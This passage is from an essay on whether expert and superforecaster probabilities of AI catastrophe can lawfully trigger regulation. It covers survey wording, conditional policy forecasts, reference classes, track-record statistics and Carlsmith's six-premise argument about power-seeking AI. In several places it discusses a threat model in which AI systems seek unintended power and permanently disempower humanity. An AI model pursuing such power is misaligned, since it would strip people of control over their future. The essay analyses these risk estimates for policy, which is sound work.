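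Grace and colleagues describe the answers as mostly consistent, which is fair for their purposes. Whichever question they used, a majority of researchers gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, which is good evidence that concern is common in the field. But a statute with a 7% threshold would apply only if the official used the median from the second question. The survey also suggests that wording affects how fast opinion appears to change. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' expected date for human-level AI performance moved 13 years closer on one phrasing and 48 years closer on another. An official who used such surveys to update an estimate would have to stick to one phrasing and justify that choice.

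### Which event, and in which future

Even with a perfect questionnaire, a legislature would still have to choose which event to ask about. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a series of surveys of experts, superforecasters and the public, shows how much the estimate depends on that choice. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of the panel's ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026.

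On one question, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

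In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters were much less worried than experts about extinction and mass death from AI. Here they were slightly more worried than experts. The two surveys had different participants, but the reversal shows that calling superforecasters "the skeptics" can mislead unless it is clear what they are skeptical about, since a person can believe both that AI will cause a fatal infrastructure failure and that humanity will survive it.

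The probability also depends on the date. Experts gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens at all, would happen by 2031, and a 50% chance that it would happen by 2035. Multiplying these by the estimated 62% chance that it ever happens gives a rough overall chance of 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. A 20% trigger would therefore be met only if the law used the 2035 date.

The panel also forecast a catastrophe directly caused by AI, defined much as in the tournament: more than 10% of humanity dead within five years. For this question the institute specified how fast AI would progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The experts' medians were these:

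| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The estimated chance of catastrophe is five times as high under rapid progress for the two later dates, and more than twelve times as high for 2030. Even the 10% estimate is below the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022 for nearly the same event without a specified scenario. The two estimates came from different sets of experts, so the difference between them reflects who was on the panel as much as the risk.

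An expert can reasonably give 2% in one scenario and 10% in the other without being inconsistent, just as a doctor can give smokers and non-smokers different odds of lung cancer. Stating the scenario also separates disagreement about how fast AI will improve from disagreement about how dangerous it will be if it does. A single number combines the two, so experts with the same overall estimate may disagree about both.

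The official, though, needs one number. Suppose the law halts training when the probability of this catastrophe by 2100 exceeds 5%. It applies if she assumes rapid progress and doesn't if she assumes slow progress. She could try to avoid the choice by weighting the two. If r is the probability of rapid progress, and for simplicity slow progress is the only alternative, the overall probability is

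2% × (1 − r) + 10% × r.

The overall probability passes 5% when r passes 37.5%. At r = 25% it is 4% and training continues, while at r = 50% it is 6% and training stops. Whether to halt training therefore depends on how fast AI will improve, and the law has to specify who decides that. A cautious legislature might reasonably tell the official to assume rapid progress. But that is a judgment about how much caution to require, and the legislature should make it openly instead of leaving it to the wording of a survey question.

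The gap between 2% and 10% also doesn't measure what a law to slow AI down would achieve. Progress could be slow because the technology had reached its limits, because a war had cut off the supply of chips, or because governments had already imposed strict rules. Each of those worlds has its own dangers, and none is the same as today's world with one new law. Optimists and pessimists among the forecasters did agree that faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt. That is a reason to think slower progress would itself lower the risk, but it doesn't show that the reduction would be eight percentage points.

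It is also hard to decide when AI has "caused" a catastrophe. Under rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance by 2100 to a catastrophe of this size from any cause, and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. Those who attributed more to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others disagreed and considered the main non-AI dangers substantial in their own right. Suppose someone designs a pathogen with a chatbot's help, and it causes a pandemic that spreads because governments respond badly. Two forecasters who agree on how likely this is may still disagree on whether to count it as an AI catastrophe.

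### Forecasts that count on the law

Forecasters on the panel also disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill 10% of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to impose protective rules first. Forecasters can sensibly account for this, and the same panel gave even odds that a major government would restrict the release of an AI system by 2030. So some of the forecasts are low partly because the forecasters expect laws that don't exist yet. If legislators cite a low forecast as a reason not to pass those laws, they remove part of the basis for that forecast.

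The problem gets worse when the forecast determines whether a law is in force. Suppose everyone agrees that the probability of catastrophe is 20% without a certain licensing law and 2% with it, and the legislature provides that the law applies whenever the official forecast exceeds 5%.

If the forecasters expect the law to be in force, they answer 2%, and that switches it off. If they expect it to be off, they answer 20%, and that switches it on. A forecaster who is unsure will give something in between. If q is the probability that the law will be in force, the forecast is

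20% − 18% × q,

which equals 5% when q is about 83%. But a forecast of exactly 5% doesn't exceed the threshold, so the law would be off and the true probability would be 20%. The forecasters can't publish any number that they would still believe after seeing its effect on the law.

In practice, a panel would meet every few months and its members would disagree, so the forecast would probably hover around 5% while the law repeatedly took effect and lapsed. The public also could not use the forecast to distinguish a technology whose danger without the law is 20% from one whose danger is 50%. Both forecasts would hover around 5%, because even for the more dangerous technology, forecasters would reach that number if they were about 94% sure that the law would apply.

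The legislature could stop the switching by keeping the law in force for ten years once the forecast has triggered it. That would give companies some certainty, but the problem would return when the ten years ended. If the forecasters expected the law to continue, they would answer 2%, and the law would then lapse even though their estimate assumed it would stay in force.

A forecasting question can exclude the expected response by asking people to assume it won't happen. The Harvard survey did this by adding to the AI researchers' question an assumption that AI companies would "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". The mean estimate in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* still rose from 50.5% to 56.9% after about an hour of talk, discussion and questions, and answers tended to rise more among people who had known less about the subject beforehand.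 A legislature also can't use a forecast that assumes no intervention to work out which intervention would help.

### Asking about a stated policy

A better remedy, proposed in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), is to ask for two forecasts. Forecasters first estimate the probability of a disaster if nobody adopts a particular policy, then estimate it again assuming the government implements the policy immediately and everything else stays the same. The first number minus the second is the policy's absolute risk mitigation. For an imaginary licensing law that lowers the probability from 20% to 2%, it is 18 percentage points.

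Assuming that a policy takes effect immediately is unrealistic, but it means forecasters don't have to guess when, and in what circumstances, a government would adopt it. Ordinary conditional questions mix those guesses with estimates of what the policy would do. Karger and colleagues give the example of a steep carbon tax, which might look useless to forecasters who expect it only after Florida is under water. Assuming immediate implementation also avoids the problem with comparing slow and rapid progress, where the two worlds may differ in many ways besides the pace of progress.

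The legislature could then rewrite the trigger so that the licensing law applies while the probability of catastrophe *without it* exceeds 5%. In the example, that probability is 20% whether or not the law is in force, so the law continues to apply and the forecasters have no reason to change their answer. But this trigger would impose the law even if it only reduced the risk from 20% to 19.9%, and a company could fairly object that so small a reduction doesn't justify the burden. The legislature therefore also needs to know how much the law would reduce the risk and what it would cost. Karger and colleagues suggest comparing policies by the risk they remove per dollar.

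Such comparisons may hold up despite some of the errors that make a trigger unreliable. If switching from percentages to odds made forecasters divide all their answers by 1,000, the licensing law would appear to reduce the risk from 0.02% to 0.002%, and the estimate would no longer reach the 5% trigger. But the law would still appear to remove nine-tenths of the risk, and it would still rank above a policy that removes half. Forecasters who disagree about the level of risk may also agree about what to do. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger speculates that people whose estimates differ tenfold might all support a liability regime for AI. However, nobody has shown that changing the format shifts all answers by the same factor, and whether a policy is worth its cost still depends on the level of risk.

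The method requires detailed questions. "A licensing law" is too vague to forecast, because its effect depends on which models need a license, what tests they must pass and whether the regulator can enforce a refusal. The question must describe the world without the policy in just as much detail. Forecasters have to know whether to assume that companies keep their voluntary safeguards, that other countries pass laws of their own, and that the government still does nothing after a disaster kills thousands of people. If the question leaves these points open, forecasters will make different assumptions, and their expectations about policy will affect the number again.

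The rewritten trigger also requires forecasts that nobody can fully check. A government either adopts a policy or doesn't, so at least one of the two forecasts always describes a world that never happens. Karger and colleagues accept this and propose reciprocal scoring, which the tournament later used for distant dates. That method can reward a shared mistake. The difficulty would grow with time. After ten years of licensing, the official would have evidence about AI under the law, but to decide whether to keep the law, she would need the probability of catastrophe in a world that had gone without it.

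## Why there is no base rate and no usable track record

Officials who regulate dams or medicines also act to prevent harms that may never happen. When a company disputes their risk estimate, they can usually cite past failures or a theory that engineers or doctors have tested. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can persuade a skeptic of a probability only through induction, deduction or personal judgment, and that all three fail for human extinction from AI.

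An inductive estimate relies on a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in similar past cases. AI has never caused an extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor think no other event in history is similar enough to provide a base rate.

One can deduce a probability from a model of how the world behaves. In one story, for example, Sherlock Holmes puts his chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is hunting for a jewel hidden in one of six busts, that neither of them knows which one, and that everything else the man does is predictable. Nobody has a model like that for AI. Some forecasts of when AI will match people assume that it will need about as many computations as a human brain, and then assume a figure for the brain. Even if both assumptions are right, they only help to estimate when powerful AI will arrive, not whether people would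 lose control of it.

The remaining basis for an estimate is personal judgment. A forecaster who offers no method can still ask for trust because of a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor call such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". They looked at the reasons participants in the 2022 tournament gave and found the sort of speculation anyone might offer. For example, AI might wipe people out by accident while cooling the planet to make computers run faster, or it might leave Earth alone because space has more resources.

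They deny that anyone can now justify a particular probability of human extinction from AI well enough for a government to restrict people because of it. They accept that people can put probabilities on unique events, and that better evidence about AI could arrive. If they are wrong, either some set of past cases is a fair guide to AI, or some forecasters have earned enough trust to be relied on without such cases.

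### The reference class problem

Suppose a 60-year-old woman who smokes and runs marathons asks her doctor how likely she is to have a heart attack in the next ten years. The rate might be 6% among women of 60, 12% among those who smoke, and 3% among those who run marathons. The doctor could look for women of 60 who do both, but there may be too few to give a reliable rate, and if the doctor keeps adding details, the group will eventually contain only the patient.

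Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Devanesan (2023), in *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, argues that it remains even if the probability is only the doctor's degree of belief. The doctor still has to decide which facts should constrain that belief, which is the same problem as choosing the right group. Devanesan draws on the philosopher Alan Hájek, who argues that every interpretation of probability faces this problem.

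Stating the condition with the number removes some of the confusion. The patient's risk can be 12% given that she smokes and 3% given that she runs marathons, without contradiction. But the doctor still has to choose which figure to use in treating her. A theory of probability could avoid the choice by allowing a person to hold any degree of belief consistent with their other beliefs. But it would then give nobody else a reason to act on the number, and a company under a halt order is entitled to such a reason.

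Insurers can manage the reference class problem because they have many customers. If their predictions for young drivers keep coming out too low, they will notice and correct them. Roth and Tolbert show in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) that making many predictions at once reduces the problem, and that purely statistical tools can then keep it small. The same tools can't solve it for an individual case such as human extinction, which could happen only once.

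Narayanan and Kapoor treat the uniqueness of events as a matter of degree. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. For car accidents, they suggest, the choice of data might change the estimate by 20%, a difference insurers can tolerate. The choice matters more for wars and treaties, and they consider AI extinction far more unique than either.

### Trying some classes on AI

People have compared human extinction from AI with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. AI could also be compared with earlier new technologies. The figures below are rough and only illustrate how much the base rate depends on the comparison chosen.

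| Reference class | Record | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Mammal species, per century | A species lasts about a million years | 0.01% |
| Large mammals of the Americas and Australia after humans arrived | Most died out | Over 50% |
| Transformations of the whole economy (farming, industry) | No human extinction in 2 cases | 25% |
| Major new technologies | No human extinction in 1,000 cases | 0.1% |

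The last two rows use Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a short record. If something has never happened in n cases, the rule gives it a probability of 1/(n + 2) in the next case. Applied to the same record, the rule gives 25% or 0.1%, depending on what counts as a case. Under the hypothetical 1% statute, training would stop if the official chose the second or third row and continue if she chose the first or fourth.

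Each class also lacks an important feature of AI. Mammoths did not help design the humans who hunted them, whereas people build AI and can change it. Farming and industry transformed the economy, but neither could make plans. Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* observes that most technologies don't destroy the world, which is a good reason to start from a low number. It adds that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts, so we can't get the answer by counting technologies and treating AI as a typical one.

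An official who averaged the four rows would have to decide how much weight to give each, and she would have no record of past cases to guide that choice. Narayanan and Kapoor also object that none of these comparisons bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would keep control of it.

### Why asteroids are different

An estimate of extinction risk can sometimes be well founded even without past extinctions. For example, scientists can estimate how often an asteroid big enough to wipe out humanity will hit the Earth. Thousands of recorded small impacts show how frequency falls as size rises. Because the same physics governs large and small rocks, scientists can extend the trend to larger impacts that nobody has seen. They can also use data from nuclear weapons tests to calculate how much energy it would take to darken the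 sky with dust and end farming worldwide.

Even a large record of small events is not enough to estimate the chance of extinction without an understanding of the underlying physics. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses a catalog of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. The death tolls follow a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack rarer by the same factor. If this pattern held up to the whole human population, the chance that a terrorist attack causes extinction in the next 50 years would be 3 in a billion.

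titotal advises against taking that figure seriously. The data cover three orders of magnitude, and the extrapolation covers seven more. If the line bends down even slightly, the true probability could be a thousand times lower. The slope also changed during those 50 years, with the exponent ranging from 1.5 to 3. Over seven orders of magnitude, the difference between those two slopes changes the answer by a factor of about 30 billion (10 to the power 1.5 × 7). Rocks don't acquire new weapons or respond to airport security, but terrorists do, so there is little reason to expect the slope to hold still.

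The same exercise would be worse for AI. titotal notes that AI has caused far too few deaths to establish a trend, and that any trend would describe present systems instead of the future ones people worry about. The exercise would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that result would not be very reassuring.

Even the asteroid figure covers only the chance of a collision. Nobody has comparable data on whether people could deflect the asteroid. But scientists can give the probability of an impact if people do nothing, and a government can use that to decide whether a deflection program is worthwhile. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that AI has no such baseline, because there is no AI if people do nothing. A forecaster also cannot easily imagine companies developing AI while doing nothing about safety, because customers want products that follow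 instructions.

### The defense of forecasting unique events

Philip Tetlock, who pioneered the study of superforecasters and helped to run the 2022 tournament, disputes the idea that unusual events have no precedents. Good Judgment's *Philip Tetlock's 10 Commandments of Superforecasting* summarizes his view as "Nothing is 100% 'unique.'" No country had ever abandoned the euro when Greece seemed likely to do so in 2015, but a forecaster could still have compared Greece's position with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. Tetlock would say the same of the collapse of the Soviet Union. On this view, a forecaster with several plausible reference classes should consult them all and then adjust for what is special about the case.

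Evidence supports this advice. From 2011 to 2015, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies ran forecasting tournaments on geopolitical events, many of which had no obvious precedent. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) report in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that their team collected over a million forecasts on more than 500 questions. The team's pooled forecasts were on the right side of 50% about 86% of the time. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* adds that forecasters who said they had used comparison classes tended to be more accurate.

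These results show that people can forecast some unprecedented events. But the questions resolved within a few years at most, so the forecasters found out when they had chosen a bad comparison. Being on the right side of 50% is also much easier than making the estimate the statute requires. Estimates of 0.1% and 10% for extinction are both below 50%, but only the 10% estimate would trigger a halt to training under the statute.

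Another argument is that numbers let people track a danger as it develops. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% by February 11, less than two weeks before the invasion. During those weeks, newspapers published confident articles on both sides. Governments also have to judge the danger of nuclear escalation from only a handful of close calls and the one war in which anyone used nuclear weapons.

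Stating probabilities as numbers also exposes contradictions that a phrase like "very unlikely" would hide. Suppose someone gives extinction from AI a chance of one in a million, and gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. If the attack happens, their estimate of extinction can't rise above one in 10,000 without contradicting the earlier estimates, because 1% of anything higher is already more than one in a million. If they would jump to one in a thousand, either the original extinction estimate was too low or it needs a better explanation.

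Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, point out that people who refuse to state a number still have a belief and act on it. Alexander imagines experts who conclude that humans are unlikely to reach Mars by 2050. A space agency would plan differently for a 5% chance than for a 25% chance, and "unlikely" could mean either. Mellers and colleagues give a real example from 1961, when the US joint chiefs of staff thought the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had roughly a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he apparently took to mean something better. The general who wrote the report later said he had expected readers to understand "not too good".

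This argument applies to critics of p(doom) too. An official who lets training continue because the danger is "speculative" has judged how likely it is, and nobody can check that judgment until she states it. Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander that people may hold and state such probabilities, and the disagreement is over what a government may do with them.

Part of Alexander's defense of such estimates supports the case against using them as legal triggers. He argues that a probability doesn't describe how much evidence is behind it, and doesn't need to. He would give the same tiny chance to the claim that vaccines cause autism, which scientists have studied exhaustively, and to the claim that drinking monkey blood does, which nobody has ever proposed. Anyone who wants to know how much work went into a number can ask. That is fine in conversation, but the 1% statute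 applies to the number alone, so it would treat a figure from decades of engineering data the same as a hunch of the same size. A legislature could require the official to examine the evidence too, but then the decision would depend mostly on the evidence.

Uncertainty can also lead an honest person to give the wrong probability. titotal imagines a friend who knows little about volcanoes and is asked for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a huge eruption in the next 50 years. The friend feels that 99% confidence in anything would be arrogant, and so says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which is about 700 times lower. The friend can look up that estimate, but there is no comparable one to check for AI catastrophe.

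### What the first results show

If no class of past events provides a base rate, the official might instead use the estimates of the forecasters with the best track records. Track records do identify real skill in some fields. In the geopolitical tournaments, Mellers and colleagues put the top 2% of forecasters into teams each year. If those forecasters had only been lucky, their scores should have fallen back toward the average, but they stayed accurate year after year on hundreds of questions about many topics.

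Of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament, the 38 that have resolved concerned AI benchmarks, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts did far better than educated members of the public.

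Both groups underestimated AI. These are the average probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

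The experts gave each outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Together, the four results would favor the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but a single mistake about the general pace of AI would skew all four forecasts, so the true advantage is closer to what one result would give. Even that smaller advantage counts against what Narayanan and Kapoor advised in 2024. They said that if any extinction estimates deserved weight, the superforecasters' did, because earlier research had found specialists to be less accurate.

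The experts' better results on these questions don't show that their 3% for extinction is the better number. The questions were about what AI can do, and the two sides disagree mainly about what happens afterward, as they did in the adversarial collaboration. Experts also did worse than superforecasters on some other technologies. People who expect technology to move fast did well on AI but badly on carbon capture. The experts' median forecast was that machines would be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024. The superforecasters' was 0.32 million, and the real figure was 0.01 million.

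In the most direct test, the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' short-range accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100 and found correlations close to zero. This did not support an earlier impression that accuracy might favor the skeptics. That impression came from the low estimates given by the best reciprocal scorers, the participants who were best at predicting other forecasters' answers. A comment on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* suggested that this skill might go along with skill at predicting events.

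Skill could still matter despite a correlation near zero, because with only 38 questions, luck has a large effect on anyone's score, and a noisy measure of skill makes a real correlation look weaker. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability of that at 1% and experts at 9%. For now, an official who chose a panel by accuracy would have no reason to expect a higher or lower estimate than from a panel chosen at random from the participants.

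Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change, or another that current trends would continue. Those rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A forecaster who dismisses every disaster will have an excellent record until one occurs. Track records are therefore biased in favor of low estimates, and a few years without a disaster can't reveal that bias.

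### How many questions would expose an overestimate

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can overestimate rare dangers by a huge factor without any visible effect on their track record. If so, a track record could never show whether 1% or one in a million was the better estimate, even with perfect reference classes.

They support this with a thought experiment. Forecasters F and G both know the true probability of every event, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except when it is below 1%, in which case G reports 1%. How many forecasts would F need to have a 95% chance of scoring better than G?

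The number of forecasts needed depends on the scoring rule. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so a 99% forecast that comes true scores −0.01 and a 1% forecast that comes true scores −4.6. The Brier score penalizes a forecaster by the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that the number is on the order of 100 million for the log score and a trillion for the Brier score.

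Those figures depend on F and G forecasting *different* events, so most of the difference between their scores comes from luck in which questions they got. In a tournament, everyone answers the same questions, and much of that luck cancels out.

The calculation for the log score goes as follows. Write ε for G's floor of 0.01 and p for a true probability below it. If the event doesn't happen, F beats G by about ε − p. If it does happen, F loses to G by ln(ε/p). F's expected gain on the question is therefore about

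ε − p − p × ln(ε/p).

Averaged over all values of p between 0 and ε, this comes to ε/4, or 0.0025. The average of the *squared* difference also comes to about ε/4, so the standard deviation is √ε/2, or 0.05. For a 95% chance that F is ahead after N such questions, the expected total gain has to be about 1.645 times the standard deviation of the total:

N × 0.0025 = 1.645 × 0.05 × √N.

This gives N ≈ 1,100. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only one question in a hundred is this rare. F and G give identical answers to the other 99, so those questions don't affect the comparison. The comparison therefore requires about 110,000 questions in all.

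If F and G are scored on different questions, the standard deviation per question is about 0.32, and the expected gain, averaged over all questions, is 0.000025. The same formula then gives a requirement of roughly 400 million questions, which agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate. Scoring F and G on the same questions reduces that number by a factor of about 4,000.

The formula slightly underestimates the number of questions needed, because it assumes a bell curve, which fits poorly when only five or six of the 1,100 rare events would happen. An exact calculation raises the figures to about 1,400 rare questions, or 140,000 of all kinds. For the Brier score, the requirement falls from a trillion to around 100,000.

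There are easier ways to catch G. Anyone can read G's forecasts and notice that none is below 1%. A large overestimate is also easier to detect than a small one. If 300 independent disasters each really had a 1% chance, there would be a 95% chance of seeing at least one. So if none happens, 1% was probably too high, and a forecaster who had said one in a million would look much better.

The number of questions needed therefore depends on the probability the law sets as its limit. About 300 questions can test a forecaster's estimates of 1%. The same test takes about 30,000 questions for estimates of one in 10,000, and about 300 million for Russell's limit of one in 100 million. For a limit that low, Narayanan and Kapoor's objection holds almost as they stated it.

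Even 1,000 questions about rare events is far more than the tournaments have offered. The 2022 tournament has 38 answers so far, and the geopolitical series had about 500 questions, mostly about events that were not especially rare. But a regulator could write thousands of questions about rare events that resolve within a year, such as whether a particular dam will fail or a particular head of government will die in office. In their 2022 proposal, Karger and colleagues also recommend the log score over the Brier score here because it is more sensitive to differences between low probabilities. A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives a log score of minus infinity, which no later scores can offset.

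Narayanan and Kapoor see that penalty as another source of inflated estimates, since it gives an unsure forecaster a reason to err on the high side. As they explain in a note, the log score rewards reporting the average of the probabilities that the forecaster considers possible. Suppose a forecaster finds three accounts of AI risk equally plausible, with implied probabilities of one in a million, one in 10,000 and 3%. The average is just over 1%, while the middle value is 0.01%. The average is the right number for calculating expected deaths, so calling it inflated is misleading. But it would trigger the 1% statute, and nearly all of it comes from one account that the forecaster thinks is probably wrong.

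### Whether skill carries over

Even if the regulator did all this and found a dozen people with superb forecasting records on dams, coups and epidemics, their skill might not extend to AI extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a brilliant election forecaster who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Few people would start preparing for aliens, because skill at predicting elections is no sign of skill at predicting alien landings.

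The comparison is a little unfair, since AI systems exist and people who forecast AI risk give reasons. Forecasting skill also carries over to some extent. The superforecasters stayed accurate on subjects from pandemics to trade, probably because habits such as revising a forecast often are useful on any subject. Mellers and colleagues found that frequent updating was the best behavioral predictor of accuracy in the geopolitical tournaments. But updating helps only when there is new information, and on many of the questions that divide forecasters about AI, there may be none until very late.

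Tetlock and his colleagues are themselves cautious about this. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that a century of research has shown how hard it is to transfer training between subjects that differ even superficially. They suggest letting forecasters practice in simulated worlds, some stable and some prone to runaway change, where the organizers know the right answers. That could show who is good at spotting a runaway process, but not whether the real world contains one, because the designers decide which simulated worlds do. After the 2022 tournament, Karger and colleagues again acknowledged limits on how well even skilled forecasters can predict rare or unprecedented events.

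Reciprocal scoring can't replace a track record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it works if forecasters get closer to the truth by trying harder and have no easier way to guess what others will say. They doubt that more effort helps when there is so little evidence to find. Since the 2022 medians are now public, a participant in a new tournament could also start from 0.38% or 3% and adjust a little. The forecasts might then move closer together, and an official could easily mistake that for progress.

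## How the structure of a risk model changes the answer

A forecaster who has no base rate and no track record can still estimate the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by listing the steps that would lead to one, estimating the probability of each, and multiplying. Each probability is conditional, meaning that it assumes the earlier steps have happened. For example, if the chance of rain tomorrow is 50%, and the chance that rain would stop a match is 20%, then the chance that rain stops the match is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%.

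An official applying the 1% statute could use such a model to show a company how she reached her number. But the number depends partly on which steps the forecaster divides the question into and how the forecaster handles uncertainty about them, so the same evidence can give an answer above or below a legal threshold.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known model of this kind is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. The model covers one kind of catastrophe, in which AI systems seek power in ways nobody intended and humanity permanently loses control by 2070. An aggregate estimate built the same way would need further chains of steps for misuse, war and other causes.

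The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". The table gives his probability for each premise and shows the result if every probability is ten percentage points lower or higher, with each capped at 100%.

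| Premise (each assumes the ones above it) | Carlsmith | Ten points lower | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2070, APS systems are possible and affordable to build | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Systems that won't seek unintended power are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
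| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| That is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically lowers the value of humanity's future | 95% | 85% | 100% |
| **All six** | **5.1%** | **1.6%** | **12.7%** |

"Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?", by Joe Carlsmith, multiplies six probabilities to estimate a 5.1% risk of catastrophe by 2070. Raising each probability by ten points, capped at 100%, gives about 13%, and lowering each by ten points gives about 1.6%. The highest result is nearly eight times the lowest, yet few people know their own opinions on such questions to within ten points. If the law stopped training at an estimated risk of 5%, Carlsmith's own values would only just stop it, and the lower ones would let it continue.

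Carlsmith reports that his central estimate moves between about 1% and 10%, partly with his mood, and that low-end and high-end probabilities for the premises give results from about 1% to 40%. He also calls the product a lower bound, because a power-seeking catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises were false. For example, a laboratory might build such systems out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for cases like that.

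In May 2022, thirteen months after publishing the report, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. The note announcing the change gives no new values for the premises, so an official using the model couldn't tell which step had become more likely. AI has advanced quickly since 2021, and the first premise now looks much more likely than 65%. Raising it to 100% and leaving the other premises unchanged gives an overall estimate of 7.9%.

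Twelve reviewers also published their own probabilities for the argument, with overall estimates ranging from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Four were below 1% and eight were above. The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest estimate, and two premises account for nearly all of the difference between his estimate and Carlsmith's. Thorstad gave 0.1% to the premise that safe systems are much harder to build and 0.5% to the premise that the damage grows into permanent disempowerment. His other four answers multiply to 4.4%, and including these two divides that by 200,000.

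### More steps, lower numbers

People who want to seem reasonable tend to avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%. When a model multiplies the probabilities of a chain of steps, that habit lowers the result. Someone who gives every step 50% will get 12.5% from three steps and about 1.6% from six, whatever the subject. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about AI, makes this objection in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He notes that Carlsmith's 5% falls between those two figures and worries that it mostly reflects the method.

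Adding steps to a risk model lowers its estimate even when each step is very likely. A commenter on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* points out that anyone can add conditions such as the universe not having collapsed in the meantime. If a forecaster is too modest to give any condition more than 99%, ten such conditions lower the estimate by about a tenth.

The statistician Nate Silver made a well-known mistake of this kind in 2015. As titotal recounts, Silver split Donald Trump's path to the Republican presidential nomination into six stages, gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, and concluded that he had about a 2% chance overall. Trump won the nomination, and Silver later accepted that the estimate had been far too low. His most likely error was ignoring how the stages were connected. A candidate who survives the first few stages probably has some strength that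 will help in the later ones, so the later probabilities should have been much higher than 50%.

titotal adds that splitting the question was not itself the mistake, because nominations do take many steps. A forecaster who ignored that would have overrated earlier outsiders who led the polls briefly and then faded. Carlsmith makes the same defense in his replies to Soares. It makes sense to break up a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, because every part has to happen for the prediction to come true. A single overall guess can hide how many things have to happen.

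Two comparisons give some evidence of how much the number of steps matters. Soares estimated the probability of catastrophe from a three-step version of the argument at 77%. He then filled in all six steps and got 69%, although nothing about AI had changed. Carlsmith's three-step version multiplies 65%, 35% and 20% to give 4.6%, close to the 5.1% from his six-step version. But he had tried to make the two consistent, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the number of steps makes little difference.

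In 2023, 21 superforecasters recruited by the forecasting company Good Judgment answered questions about each of Carlsmith's premises and about the argument as a whole. Their median probability for all the premises being true was 1%, but multiplying their medians for the six separate premises gives only 0.2%. The two figures don't have to match exactly, but the choice between them determines whether the panel straddles the statute's threshold or falls well below it.

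### Chains that lead to safety

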